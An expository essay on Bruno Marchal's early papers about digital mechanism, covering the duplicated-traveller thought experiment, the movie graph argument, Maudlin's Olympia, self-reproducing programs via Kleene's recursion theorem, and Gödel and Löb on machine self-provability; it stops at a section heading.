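# Bruno Marchal's early papers on mechanism, personal identity and dreaming machines, 1988 to 1995

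## The question behind the papers and the ideas they use

Bruno Marchal is a Brussels mathematician and logician. Between 1988 and the mid-1990s he wrote a few short papers and one long report about what follows if a person is a digital machine, meaning that she would survive having her parts replaced by suitable digital ones. This supposition is called digital mechanism (Marchal later prefers "computationalism"). The papers belong to the philosophy of mind, though most of their tools come from mathematical logic and the theory of computation. By the end of the period, this work had led him to claim that if digital mechanism is true, the laws of physics must follow from the psychology of machines, and not the other way round.

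An amoeba reproduces by splitting in two. The question behind all these papers is whether it survives the split and, if it does, whether either half could prove it.

In *The Amoeba's Secret*, a memoir written around 2000 and published in English much later, Marchal (2023) traces the question to a talk on microbes he gave at school in 1963, when he was eight. He wanted to know how long an amoeba lives. It divides about every fifty hours, so the answer depends on whether division is a kind of death. If an amoeba survives one division, it should survive the next, which is just like it, and so on without end, but he had no reason to think it survived the first. He tried the rule that no corpse means no death, but dropped it when he noticed that a hydra can digest an amoeba and leave no corpse.

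The difficulty that stayed with Marchal was about proof. Suppose the two halves of the amoeba are exactly alike. If one claims to be the original, the other can make the same claim on the same grounds. So even if the amoeba does survive, it cannot prove this to anyone else. Marchal points out that the argument depends on the halves being exactly alike, since any difference would give one of them something to argue from. The argument does not settle whether the amoeba survives.

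### Mechanism as a hypothesis

Marchal assumes mechanism and asks what else must then be true, whereas philosophers since Descartes have argued for or against it. In the memoir he remarks, with some surprise, that this approach seems to be original. His argument has the form of a mathematical proof, so a reader who disagrees with the conclusion has to reject an assumption or find a mistake in a step. People on opposite sides can therefore use the same argument. Someone who is certain that matter is fundamental, for example, may accept every step and treat the argument as a refutation of mechanism. Marchal explicitly allows for this and declines to say which way he leans.

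He wrote that description after the work was finished, and memoirs often make past events seem neater than they were. But Jean-Paul Delahaye had already described the project the same way in a 1998 column for the magazine Pour la Science. Delahaye wrote that Marchal had by then spent about ten years exploring the consequences of the hypothesis, without prejudging whether it was valid.

### Machines and universal machines

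The word "machine" is awkward here because it suggests kettles and sewing machines. In the long report, *Conscience et mécanisme* ("Consciousness and mechanism"), Marchal admits that the word is hard to define. He quotes Jacques Lafitte, an early twentieth-century writer on machines, who thought it futile to try because nobody knows what machines are still to come. Marchal settles for the idea Descartes and Hobbes shared, that a machine has finitely many elementary parts at any moment and that their behaviour determines the behaviour of the whole. The number of parts may grow as the machine works. A machine need not be made of metal or built by a human, so a living cell could qualify.

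Descartes held that animals and human bodies are machines in this sense, but that the human mind is not. One of his reasons was that a finite being cannot conceive of the infinite, whereas he could. Hobbes agreed about finite beings but denied that people conceive of the infinite. This leaves two separate questions, whether a human being can conceive of it and whether a machine can. Another of Descartes's reasons was that a machine performs only the tasks for which its organs are arranged, while reason can cope with any situation. That was a good argument for its time, but it fails if a single machine can also be universal.

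A universal machine can imitate any other digital machine if given a description of it. Alan Turing defined one in 1936, and an ordinary computer is another, if we ignore the limits of its memory. The description is the program, and changing it lets the machine do a different task without any change to its mechanism.

Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a universal machine can compute every function that any definite procedure can compute, so no other kind of machine could compute more. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "definite procedure" is an informal notion. Part of the evidence for it is that Emil Post, Turing, Church and Andrei Markov started from quite different formalisms and arrived at the same class of functions.

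Marchal also tells how the logician Stephen Kleene came to believe the thesis by trying to refute it. Church had proposed that the computable functions are those one can define in his own formal system, the lambda calculus. Every definition in that system is a finite string of symbols, so one can list them all, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length: f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Now define a new function by

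g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

It seems that anyone can compute g by looking up the nth function, applying it to n and adding one. But if g is itself on the list, at place k, then g(k) = fₖ(k), because g is fₖ, and g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, by the definition of g. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1. So g appears to be a computable function that Church's system leaves out, and the same argument would work against any rival system.

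In fact g is definable in Church's system and is on the list. But the computation of g(k) never finishes, because to find g(k) the machine must first find g(k), so g(k) has no value and there is no contradiction. Kleene's trick, known as diagonalisation, therefore stays within the computable functions, provided these include functions that give no answer for some inputs. But no machine can pick out exactly the functions on the list that always give an answer. If one could, applying the trick to those functions alone would produce a real contradiction. Kurt Gödel, who had doubted the thesis for a while, remarked in 1946 that computability escapes diagonalisation by "a kind of miracle", whereas his own theorems had shown that provability does not escape it.

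For Marchal's purposes, the thesis makes the choice of machine irrelevant. He compares this to geometry, where the important theorems do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Without the thesis, the claim "I am a digital machine" would leave open which kind of machine is meant.

### The level of substitution

The hypothesis is about replacing parts of the body, and it is usually introduced by imagining them replaced one at a time. Delahaye's version is set in 2098. A Monsieur Martin, who has a progressive disease, already has an artificial kidney, lung and heart, artificial limbs and a replacement skin, and has noticed nothing abnormal after each operation. Then the disease appears to reach his brain. His doctor records the brain's state and programs an equivalent, neuron by neuron, in a computer that fits inside his skull. Martin wakes two hours later and again feels no great change.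 For Marchal, a digital mechanist is somebody who thinks she would survive this last operation as she would the first.

Audiences often object that hearts and brains are not alike, because I would still be myself with another man's heart, but if I received his brain, he would be the one who survived, in my body. Marchal agrees, but replies that the surgeon has to work at the right level. Replacing a chapter of Proust with a chapter of *Alice in Wonderland* spoils the book, but replacing each letter with a fresh copy of the same letter leaves the book as it was. A substitution level is a level of description fine enough that a person survives being replaced by a digital copy made at that level. For a heart, "something that pumps at the right rate" may be fine enough. For a brain, the level might be that of neurons, molecules or something finer.

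Digital mechanism is the claim that such a level exists. It does not specify the level, and Marchal adds in the memoir that a machine can only bet on its own level, because it cannot determine it with certainty. The hypothesis is therefore more modest than the idea that a brain is a network of neurons which engineers could copy. It is also harder to test, since a failed copy at the level of neurons would show only that this level was too coarse.

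By 2000 Marchal stated the hypothesis as a combination of the bet on a level, Church's thesis, and "arithmetical realism", the view that the truths of arithmetic hold independently of us. That later formulation is not, by itself, evidence that the 1988 papers combined all three.

### Three forms of mechanism

People who say they believe in mechanism may mean quite different things by it. In *Conscience et mécanisme* Marchal separates these claims:

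- **Behaviourist mechanism:** some machines can behave as thinking beings do.
- **Strong mechanism:** some machines can think.
- **Indexical mechanism:** I am a machine. An indexical is a word like "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, so you can make the same claim about yourself.

Each claim has a digital version, which replaces "machine" with "digital machine". The digital behaviourist claim is roughly the one in Turing's 1950 paper on whether a machine could pass for a human being in conversation. Philosophers call the digital strong claim "strong AI". Marchal works only with the digital indexical claim, which is digital mechanism proper.

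Indexical mechanism implies strong mechanism, provided we grant that human beings think. If I am a machine and I think, then some machine thinks. Strong mechanism implies behaviourist mechanism, because a machine that thinks can presumably behave like something that thinks.

Marchal argues that neither converse holds. A machine might pass for a thinker without being one, and he cites Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book and Keith Gunderson's criticism of Turing's test in support. A strict behaviourist would reject this, since he holds that thinking is nothing beyond behaviour, so the argument is only as strong as the case against behaviourism. The inference from strong to indexical mechanism fails for a reason that doesn't depend on that case. Even if machines can think, other things might think too, and we might be among them. Marchal notes that Hao Wang had reasoned similarly in 1974, and complains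 that many philosophers make the inference anyway. If he is right, even a machine that undeniably thought would not prove the hypothesis of his papers.

### From the amoeba to logic, 1963 to 1986

Marchal's memoir is almost the only source for the years before the first papers. He wrote it partly from memory and partly from old diaries, and it is more trustworthy where he cites a diary than where he recalls what a book meant to him at sixteen.

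In the late 1960s two textbooks led Marchal towards opposite answers about whether an amoeba can copy itself exactly. James Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* presented the cell as machinery that runs on a code. The cell's molecules are replaced while its organisation persists, which suggested that an amoeba does make another amoeba identical to itself. Linus Pauling's *General Chemistry* seemed to make the molecules depend on equations over continuous quantities. If the continuous detail matters, perhaps no exact copy is possible, and the argument about the indistinguishable halves would lack its premise.

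Marchal still had this worry after he left school. In *Re: Bruno's Brussels Thesis*, a mailing-list reply to a translator of *Conscience et mécanisme*, Marchal (2009) reproduces a passage according to which biology supports indexical mechanism only relative to the laws of chemistry. If those laws turned out not to be mechanisable, mechanism would be weaker and perhaps refuted. The same passage addresses a popular argument from quantum mechanics, that we are not machines because mechanism is deterministic and our relation to the world is not. Marchal denies that mechanism is deterministic, which is surprising and makes sense only once one considers duplicating people.

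In 1971, in a London bookshop, Marchal found *Gödel's Proof* by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, a short popular account of Gödel's theorems. He recalls discovering two things in it. First, formal expressions can use a code to refer to themselves or reproduce themselves, which gave him a sort of amoeba that did not depend on chemistry or the continuum. Second, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, which reminded him of the amoeba that cannot prove it has survived. At this stage this was only a resemblance, because Gödel's result is a theorem about formal proof, while the amoeba's problem is about what evidence one twin could offer another. Marchal does not claim to have understood it all at once, and he had not yet heard of Turing machines.

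He went on to study mathematics at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and gave up logic after finishing in 1977. Around 1980 the old question came back to him as a thought experiment about teleportation. A device scans a traveller in sufficient detail, destroys him, and rebuilds him somewhere else from the recorded information. For a year Marchal asked his friends whether they would get in, to the point of annoying them, and noted their answers in his diary. The teleporter is a better teaching example than the amoeba, partly because nobody has to imagine being a protozoan. In addition, a person who accepts the machine as a means of transport, unlike one who refuses to get in, has already conceded that her identity does not lie in the particular matter she is made of.

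Marchal says he grasped the point of Church's thesis only when a friend demonstrated a TRS-80, an early home computer. He then saw that the formal systems that had fascinated him in 1971 were machines, and that computers were universal machines. Judson Webb's book *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics* argued that Gödel's theorem confirms Church's thesis, which was the connection Marchal had been looking for. Webb's argument opposed that of the philosopher John Lucas, who had used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I* covered much of what Marchal had wanted to write about teleportation, but neither editor connected teleportation to Gödel, which made Marchal doubt his own hunch.

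He eventually returned to logic through his work at a molecular biology unit of the university. He was developing ANIMA, a program that learned by correcting itself at several levels of self-description, and had to relearn the mathematics of self-reference to do it. In 1986 he bought George Boolos's *The Unprovability of Consistency* and Craig Smoryński's *Self-Reference and Modal Logic*. Both are about provability logic, the logic of what a machine can prove about its own proofs.

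### The texts

The writings that came out of this are few:

- 1988: "Informatique théorique et philosophie de l'esprit" ("Theoretical computer science and philosophy of mind"), in the proceedings of a colloquium in Toulouse. This is the paper with the movie graph argument.
- 1988: "Une machine peut-elle penser ? Quelques regards timides" ("Can a machine think? A few timid glances"), six pages in the record of a Belgian inter-university seminar on mathematical logic.
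- 1990: an article on theoretical foundations for artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*.
- 1991: "Mechanism and Personal Identity", in the proceedings of WOCFAI 91, a conference on the foundations of artificial intelligence.
- 1992: "Amoeba, Planaria, and Dreaming Machines", in the MIT Press proceedings of a 1991 conference on artificial life.
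- 1994 or 1995: *Conscience et mécanisme*, the long Brussels report, which includes the Universal Dovetailer, a program that runs all programs.

Marchal lists the 1990 article as pages 104 to 117, but the PhilArchive catalogue, which gives its title in English as *Theoretical foundations for artificial-intelligence and philosophy of the mind* (1990), ends it at page 107, which would make it a note rather than a full article. The online versions of the 1991 and 1992 papers contain a conversion error. In *Conscience et Mecanisme*, the message announcing that he had posted them, Marchal (2004) warns that the box used in modal formulas became two commas in the 1991 paper and one comma in the 1992 paper.

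The date of the long report is less certain than the rest. Marchal lists it among his publications under 1994, as a Brussels "thesis", in quotation marks. In the 2004 message he calls it the 1995 thesis and adds that he never defended it, but in the 2009 message he calls it "my 1994 thesis". In the memoir it is a 1995 technical report of IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence institute in Brussels where he then worked. Perhaps he finished it in 1994 and the institute issued it in 1995, though he does not say so in any of these places. The report cites a work from 1993, so he cannot have completed it before then.

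## The 1988 Toulouse paper: duplicated persons and the movie graph

The teleporter that Marchal pestered his friends about in 1980 sends one traveller to one place. But a machine that sends a description of a person can send it to two places, which raises the problem of the amoeba again, this time for a person. Marchal later cites his 1988 Toulouse paper, "Informatique théorique et philosophie de l'esprit", for this experiment and for the movie graph argument, with which he tries to show that a digital mechanist cannot tie consciousness to the physical activity of a brain. Russell Standish, who helped to translate the memoir, lists the paper as pages 193 to 227 of the proceedings in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish 2016), which makes it 35 pages long. Marchal retold both arguments many times, and some of the familiar details, such as the cities and the name of the dreamer, may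 be later than 1988.

### One traveller, two cities

In the later versions, the traveller starts in Brussels. A scanner records her body at her substitution level and destroys it, and machines in Washington and Moscow each build a copy from the record.

If she accepts digital mechanism, she expects to survive an ordinary trip to Moscow or Washington and, barring breakdowns, is certain of finding herself at her destination. When the operator sends the record to both cities, what happens in one city doesn't make the copy in the other any worse. So if she would survive either trip by itself, she survives both.

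The traveller cannot predict which city she will see when the door opens, even if she knows everything about the machines and the process is fully deterministic. If she predicts Moscow, the copy in Washington will remember that prediction and find it wrong. Predicting Washington fails in the same way for the copy in Moscow. Predicting both fails too, since nothing connects the two copies and neither will see two cities at once. An engineer watching from outside can correctly predict that there will be one woman in each city, each remembering Brussels, but he still cannot tell the traveller which city she will see.

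Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. The third person is what an outside observer such as the engineer describes, and the first person is what the subject of the experiment experiences and records. Marchal later has the traveller carry a diary into the machine, which scans, destroys and rebuilds it along with her, while the engineer's notebook stays outside. This results in two diaries and one notebook, whose accounts differ. In the memoir Marchal calls the distinction an advance that made his argument easier to explain, so the 1988 version may not have used these labels.

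This is why he denies that mechanism is deterministic. Delahaye, who told the story with the Moon and Mars in Pour la Science, compares this indeterminism with that of quantum mechanics. Some physicists have tried to restore determinism in quantum mechanics by adding hidden variables, unknown quantities that would fix each outcome. That cannot work for the traveller, because nothing is hidden from her.

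Delahaye also gives each destination a probability of 50 per cent, because the traveller has no reason to favour either. He adds that a survey of arrivals after many trips would find exactly half in each place. He then imagines that a third machine has secretly intercepted the signal and built another copy on Saturn. If the chance of Mars is now one in three, the traveller's probabilities depend on a machine she has never heard of. The claim that she cannot predict her destination seems safer than any particular probability.

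Suppose that everyone who steps out of a machine writes W or M in her diary, flies back to Brussels and steps in again, for ten rounds. The number of travellers doubles each time, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 diaries at the end, and each possible sequence of ten letters appears in exactly one of them. Of these, 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 record each city exactly five times, and 672 record Washington four, five or six times. One diary records Washington ten times in a row, and its owner may well believe that she has discovered a law. Any sequence the traveller predicted at the start matches only one of the 1,024 diaries. Most of the diaries look like records of coin tosses, although the procedure involves no chance and the engineer could have written out all of them in advance.

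### Is there anything left to be uncertain about?

A critic may say that the traveller knows before she leaves where she will end up. Both copies are equally the later person, so she will be in both Washington and Moscow. She could be uncertain only if she were ignorant of some fact, and the critic cannot see what that fact would be.

Marchal replies by appealing to the diaries. He accepts "she will be in both cities" as the engineer's description, but the traveller was asking what she would find herself writing. Neither diary contains the entry "I am in both cities". One contains a W and the other an M, and each diarist can add that she had no way of working out which letter it would be.

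This shows that no prediction naming a city comes out true in both diaries, whereas "I shall see exactly one city" does, but it doesn't show that there was an unknown fact, before the journey, about which diary would be hers. The critic can say that "my next entry" doesn't refer to a particular entry when there will be two. Standish accepts the indeterminacy, yet he comes close to saying the same thing. He holds that even an omniscient god could not know what you will experience next, because the question of which future "you" is the real one is ill-posed. So one can accept the indeterminacy as a limit on prediction without supposing that the traveller is ignorant of anything, but it is then harder to say why she should give each city a probability of one half.

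The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Seymour (2019) recounts in *L'identité personnelle n'est pas ce qui importe* that Parfit sends his traveller to Mars by the same kind of machine and holds that she is the person who regains consciousness there. Division is harder because, Parfit reasons, a person who divides cannot be identical with both of the resulting people, since they are not identical with each other, and nothing favours one over the other. He concludes that she is neither, and that this is much less bad than it sounds, because her psychological relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. On his view, once she knows this, the question "but which one shall I be?" is empty.

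Parfit would therefore side with the critic. But Marchal's question about the diaries still stands, because it is about what each copy will find written and does not require either copy to be identical with the traveller. Parfit and Marchal disagree instead about whether the amoeba survives its division. If Parfit is right, there may be nothing further to know about this. Marchal holds in the memoir that the question has an answer, which the amoeba can bet on but nobody can communicate in the third person.

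### From a lecture on graphs to a film

The movie graph began as an eight-hour presentation on computing that Marchal gave in 1982, during his community service, at Arlon in Belgium, with simultaneous translation into Italian. Its theme was that computers are graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a computer is one because it consists of simple switches joined by wires. The text was published in 1983 as "L'elaboratore è un grafo" ("The computer is a graph") in an Italian journal on the teaching of mathematics and science. Marchal calls this article the progenitor of the movie graph, presumably because it gave him the idea of a computer as a network whose whole activity one could lay out and look at.

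The film appears in Marchal's diary for 1984 as the "movie graph paradox". He still believed then that matter was fundamental, so he took the paradox as a serious difficulty for mechanism and an argument for something like dualism. By his 1986 diary he had changed his mind and was using the same reasoning against materialism. He first published the argument in the Toulouse paper in 1988.

The movie graph argument is directed against physical supervenience, the thesis that conscious experience depends on the physical activity of a particular brain or computer. Experience supervenes on activity if there can be no difference in experience without some difference in activity. A machine that goes through exactly the same activity twice must therefore support the same experience both times. Most materialists who accept mechanism also accept physical supervenience, often without noticing that it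 is a further assumption.

### Alice's dream

In November 2008 Marchal explained the movie graph argument to a mailing list. In *MGA 2* (Marchal 2008), Alice, who has an artificial brain made of logic gates, dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chooses a dream because a dreamer receives almost nothing from the outside world and does almost nothing to it, so he can leave the environment out. He also saves the state of the network of gates at the start of the dream, which lets him run the same stretch again.

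He then rebuilds the brain so that a camera can film it. The position of the gates does not affect the computation, so he flattens the network onto a plane. (Wires will cross, but a crossing can also be built from gates.) Electricity is not essential either, so he replaces the currents with laser beams. The network lies between two glass plates in a special fluid, where light falling on a connection from outside triggers the same beam that the connection would normally carry. Marchal admits that this would be very hard to make, but his argument only requires that it be possible in principle.

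He films the plate while Alice dreams. Later he restarts the network from the saved state, but one of the gates fails. He projects the film onto the plate, aligned with it and at the right speed, and the light supplies the signal that the failed gate should have sent. The rest of the network carries on as before. More gates then fail, until all of them have failed and the film supplies every state.

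It is hard to deny that Alice goes on dreaming when only one gate is dead. Mechanists hold that an individual gate has no intelligence, and the gate after the dead one behaves the same way whether its light comes from a neighbour or from a projector. The same reasoning seems to apply to each further failure. If her dream stops at some point, a believer in physical supervenience has to explain what difference in the activity stopped it.

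Kory Heath, replying to Marchal on the list, restated the problem using Conway's Game of Life instead of glass and lasers. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. Heath imagined a run that contains conscious creatures, with every step stored. Replaying the stored steps is like flipping through a picture book, and he thought a mechanist would find it difficult to call that conscious. But we could also compute half the cells by the rule and copy the other half from the store. Heath asked what we should then say about a creature whose brain is half computed and half copied. Stathis Papaioannou asked what was wrong with saying that the copied run was conscious too.

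When all the gates are dead, a believer in physical supervenience faces a dilemma. If Alice is not dreaming, the plate has gone through the same activity without the same experience, so physical supervenience is false. If she is dreaming, her dream depends on the projection of a film. Marchal (2008) gives two arguments in *MGA 3* that a dream cannot depend on such a projection.

One of them uses the principle that if a system does its job without using some part, it will still do its job when that part is removed. For example, if someone only ever uses 990 of their computer's thousand processors, they can throw the other ten away. In the projected film, no part of the picture acts on any other part. So Marchal cuts a hole in the screen and enlarges it until the screen is gone, then does the same to the film, which leaves an empty projector producing Alice's dream.

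In the other argument, Marchal imagines a planet where people watch films from trains. Huge frames stand beside the track with a lamp behind each, and the passengers see a moving picture because the train carries them past at the right speed. Alice can dream without anyone watching the film, so the train can run empty, and then it isn't needed at all. He takes away the lamps as well. Only a row of motionless pictures remains, but physical supervenience was supposed to tie experience to activity.

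An obvious objection to the argument from holes is that Alice's dream might depend on the whole pattern of light, which a hole in the film changes even if it disturbs nothing elsewhere. The railway avoids this problem but raises one about time. Abram Demski objected that once the frames stand along a track, it is unclear what makes one of them later than another for Alice. In the exchange that followed, Marchal granted that this argument had a "little weakness" because relativity has no single universal clock.

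### What the network would have done

Many mechanists will want to reject an earlier step of the argument. They will say that a computation depends on what the machine would have done with other inputs, as well as on the states it actually passes through. In a small example from Standish, one program applies "and" to two registers and another applies "or". If both registers hold the same value, the two programs pass through the same states and produce the same result. They are still different programs, because their results would have differed if the registers had held different values.

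Alice's intact network satisfies this condition. If one gate had stayed dark, the gates connected to it would have responded accordingly. Under the projector, the gates do whatever the film makes them do, regardless of their neighbours. The mechanist can therefore say that Alice's program and her dream stopped as the gates failed. He can also keep physical supervenience if he counts the connections between gates as part of the physical activity on which the dream depends.

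Tim Maudlin, an American philosopher, makes the same objection in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) to a story by Arnold Zuboff in *The Mind's I*, the anthology that Marchal read in the early 1980s. Zuboff imagines cutting the links between a brain's neurons and attaching to each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments. Maudlin argues that each neuron would then fire regardless of what the others did, so the brain would no longer run the same program. As it stands, the movie graph is open to this objection, which Maudlin's own argument is designed to withstand.

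### Olympia

Maudlin asks how little a machine can do and still be conscious. He starts with a computational theory of consciousness. Under this theory, any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has, say, a toothache, and no machine has one without performing some nontrivial computation. Klara is a machine that runs the program. It can be made of anything, but its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty, which it reads, fills and drains.

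Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. Where she returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at that later place in the row and joins it to the first with a pipe, so that the two fill and empty together. A simple arm can then travel from left to right and fill or drain each trough as Klara would have. By itself this arm computes nothing of interest, because it only repeats what happened before, like Marchal's film, and would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

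Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and connects it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds frozen at the corresponding step. If a trough has the wrong contents, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any input, so it is running the program. But on the original data no float moves, and all the copies of Klara stay still throughout.

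According to the computational theory, Olympia has a toothache when the copies are connected and none when they are not. Yet the physical activity is the same in both cases: an arm moves along a row of troughs. Maudlin then supposes that the chains rust. At some moment they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and from then on Olympia no longer runs the program. Nothing else changes, because no chain was going to pull anything. It would be very odd if her toothache stopped at that moment.

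Maudlin argues that the connected copies do not change the activity just by being ready to act. He compares them to pins on a pinball table that the ball never touches. If we remove some of these pins, the ball runs exactly as before, though it would have run differently after a different push. He also imagines recording every neuron in a brain on two occasions. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that the brain used on neither occasion. The recordings are identical, but a computationalist who gives up physical supervenience has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

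The same device can repair the movie graph. Idle copies of Alice's network sit beside the plate, one for each moment of the dream, and a copy takes over if any state departs from the film. The system would now respond correctly in other circumstances, even though the copies never do anything. Marchal leaves this repair as an exercise for the reader.

Maudlin had presented an early version of his argument in Pittsburgh in January 1988, and Marchal regards the two arguments as independent, which fits the dates. In another message, Marchal (2009) says that both show computationalism to be incompatible with physical supervenience. Marchal keeps computationalism and attaches consciousness to the computation itself, while Maudlin keeps physical supervenience and concludes that running a program is never enough for a mind.

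Their conclusions are less opposed than this suggests. Maudlin says his argument does not rule out that a brain made of silicon, or even water pipes, might be conscious, because its parts could act on one another as neurons do. On his view, a patient with a digital brain might therefore survive, but her survival would depend on how the new brain's parts act on one another, and she could not infer it from the program alone.

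Several people have challenged Maudlin's Olympia argument. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computation, so a computational theory of consciousness remains possible. Standish reports an objection from Colin Klein, who classes Olympia as an oracle machine, one that looks up answers from an outside source, and doubts that consciousness depends on this kind of computation. Standish himself points out that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the other inputs occur in other branches, where the copies of Klara are active. He therefore thinks that the conflict with physical supervenience arises only in a single, classical universe.

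In the memoir Marchal describes Maudlin's proof as "more informative than mine" without saying why. One clear advantage is that Maudlin's arm moves along the troughs in the same way whether or not the chains would hold, whereas Marchal has to persuade us that light from a projector is as good as light from a neighbouring gate. By 2008 Marchal had been wondering whether the movie graph was complete without Maudlin's proof. In *MGA 3* he decided that it was, but he went on using Olympia against people who asked about other inputs.

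## The papers of 1991 and 1992: programs that reproduce, regenerate and dream

An amoeba copies itself, without the operator who copies the traveller in Marchal's 1988 thought experiments. His next two conference papers, "Mechanism and Personal Identity" (1991) and "Amoeba, Planaria, and Dreaming Machines" (1992), are part of his attempt to treat mathematically both self-copying and the survivor's inability to prove that she has survived.

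The title of the 1991 paper names the subject of the Toulouse paper, but the 1991 paper contains formulas of modal logic, originally the logic of necessity and possibility. So by then Marchal was using logic as well as thought experiments to study personal identity. He also lists a nine-page chapter on modal logic among his publications for 1988. The 1992 paper contains such formulas too, and adds planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow from fragments. Marchal studied them between 1982 and 1985, and recalls in the memoir that they inspired his approach to regeneration through Gödel's methods. The examples and formulations in the memoir may be later than the two papers.

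### A program that writes itself out

It is not obvious how anything could contain complete instructions for making itself. If a program contains a full description of itself, that description seems to need its own description, and so on without end.

Diagonalisation, the trick Kleene used against Church's thesis, avoids the regress. Marchal introduces it with a riddle: if DA gives AA, DB gives BB and DC gives CC, what does DD give? D is an instruction that turns any x into x applied to x, so DD gives DD. Marchal concludes that any environment rich enough for replicators is also rich enough for self-replicators.

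This can look like a play on letters, so he also gives an example with a machine that edits text. The operation "subst" takes two quoted texts and puts the first wherever the letter X occurs in the second. For instance, subst('abc', 'baX') gives baabc. Now consider

subst('subst(X,X)', 'subst(X,X)').

The second text contains two Xs, and the machine replaces each of them with the first text. The result is the expression we started from. (For this to work exactly, the inserted text has to keep its quotation marks, which the example with abc drops.)

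There is no regress because the program contains the short text subst(X,X) rather than a full description of itself. It uses this text in two ways, as a template and as the text inserted into that template. A cell also uses its DNA in two ways, translating it into proteins and copying it.

In *Machine Self-Reference*, John Case, whose work Marchal taught in Brussels, makes a similar point using a robot. The robot uses a mirror to copy part of its own program onto a board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete low-level model of itself without containing an infinite series of smaller models. Case adds that a program without a mirror can get such a model by a mechanism logically similar to how single-celled organisms replicate.

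### Programs that use their own description

A program can do more with its description than print it. Let T be any transformation that a machine can carry out, and let E be an instruction that turns x into T(xx), the result of transforming x applied to x. Then EE gives T(EE), so EE is a program that applies T to its own description. For example, if T makes a copy with one small change, EE is an amoeba that mutates.

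This is the idea of Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable function f of two arguments, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

p(y) = f(p, y).

On the right, p stands for the program's own description. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, dates the result to 1938 and states informally that a program can access its own code. *From Turing machines to computer viruses* (2012) treats the theorem as essential for understanding how programs replicate.

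The theorem also implies a limit on what machines can do. No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose there were such a program, called STOP?. By Kleene's theorem, we could write another program that runs STOP? on its own code and then does the opposite of what STOP? answers. It would run for ever if STOP? answered that it halts, and halt otherwise, so STOP? would be wrong about this program either way.

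### The planarian

A planarian program has to do more than an amoeba program, because each of its parts must be able to rebuild the whole. Kleene's theorem provides a simple way to do this. Suppose the worm has a head, a trunk and a tail. Each part runs the same program p but also carries a number, 1, 2 or 3, that determines which part it is. While all three parts are present, each does its own job. When some are missing, p writes out copies of its own description with the missing numbers. If we cut the worm into its three parts, each part regrows the other two, and we end up with three worms.

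This resembles the biology in that nearly all the cells of an animal carry the same genome but use it differently. But in a real fragment, chemical processes determine which end should grow the head, while here the number determines it immediately. A piece smaller than one of the numbered parts would also lack a complete program and could not regrow.

Cutting a planarian in two raises the same question as the division of an amoeba: which of the two resulting animals is the original? The planarian's case is less symmetrical because only one half keeps the old head, which could be a reason to consider that half the original. But once both halves have regenerated, the two worms may have exactly the same program.

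In a later article, Marchal uses diagonalisation to derive both self-reproduction "in the Amoeba's way" and regeneration "in the flatworm Planaria's way". Between 1992 and 1994 he wrote "amoebas" and "planarians" in the programming language LISP and added them to the long report.

### What a machine can prove about itself

Diagonalisation works on sentences as well as programs. The relevant machines prove theorems of arithmetic. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, a formal system based on the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Marchal calls it the *Escherichia coli* of research on self-reference. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can code them as numbers. "There is a proof of p" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, and the machine can prove theorems about its own proofs.

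Marchal uses these symbols:

- **□p** means that the machine proves p.
- **◊p** is short for ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not". It means that the machine does not refute p.
- **⊥** is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and **⊤** is a trivial truth such as 1 = 1.

So ◊⊤, which is the same as ¬□⊥, means that the machine is consistent: it never proves a contradiction.

Commas replace the boxes in the online copies of both papers, where a formula such as Marchal's sample ◊□p → ¬□□p would appear as ◊,p → ¬,p.

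Diagonalisation gives a sentence q that the machine can prove equivalent to ¬□q, "q is not provable". Suppose the machine proves only truths. If q were false, it would be provable, and the machine would prove a falsehood. So q is true but the machine cannot prove it, which is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

His second theorem gives a more natural example. If a machine of this kind is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. The machine can even prove this about itself:

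◊⊤ → ¬□◊⊤.

The logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sort of sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. It might be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without contradiction. M. H. Löb answered him in 1955 by proving that if a machine proves □p → p, it also proves p, so Henkin's sentence is provable.

Löb's proof adapts a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. The joke proof uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

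A machine cannot carry out this proof, because Alfred Tarski showed that it cannot define truth for its own sentences in its own language. It can define provability, however. Suppose it has proved □p → p, and let s be a sentence that it can prove equivalent to □s → p. It can then reason as follows:

1. If □s, then □(□s → p), because s is equivalent to □s → p.
2. If □s, then □□s, because the machine can check its own proofs.
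3. So if □s, then □p, by putting these two proofs together.
4. So if □s, then p, because □p → p.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to s, so the machine has proved s. It can therefore prove □s, and with step 4 it proves p.

Gödel's second theorem follows if we take p to be ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that the machine is consistent, so a machine that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥.

### G and G*

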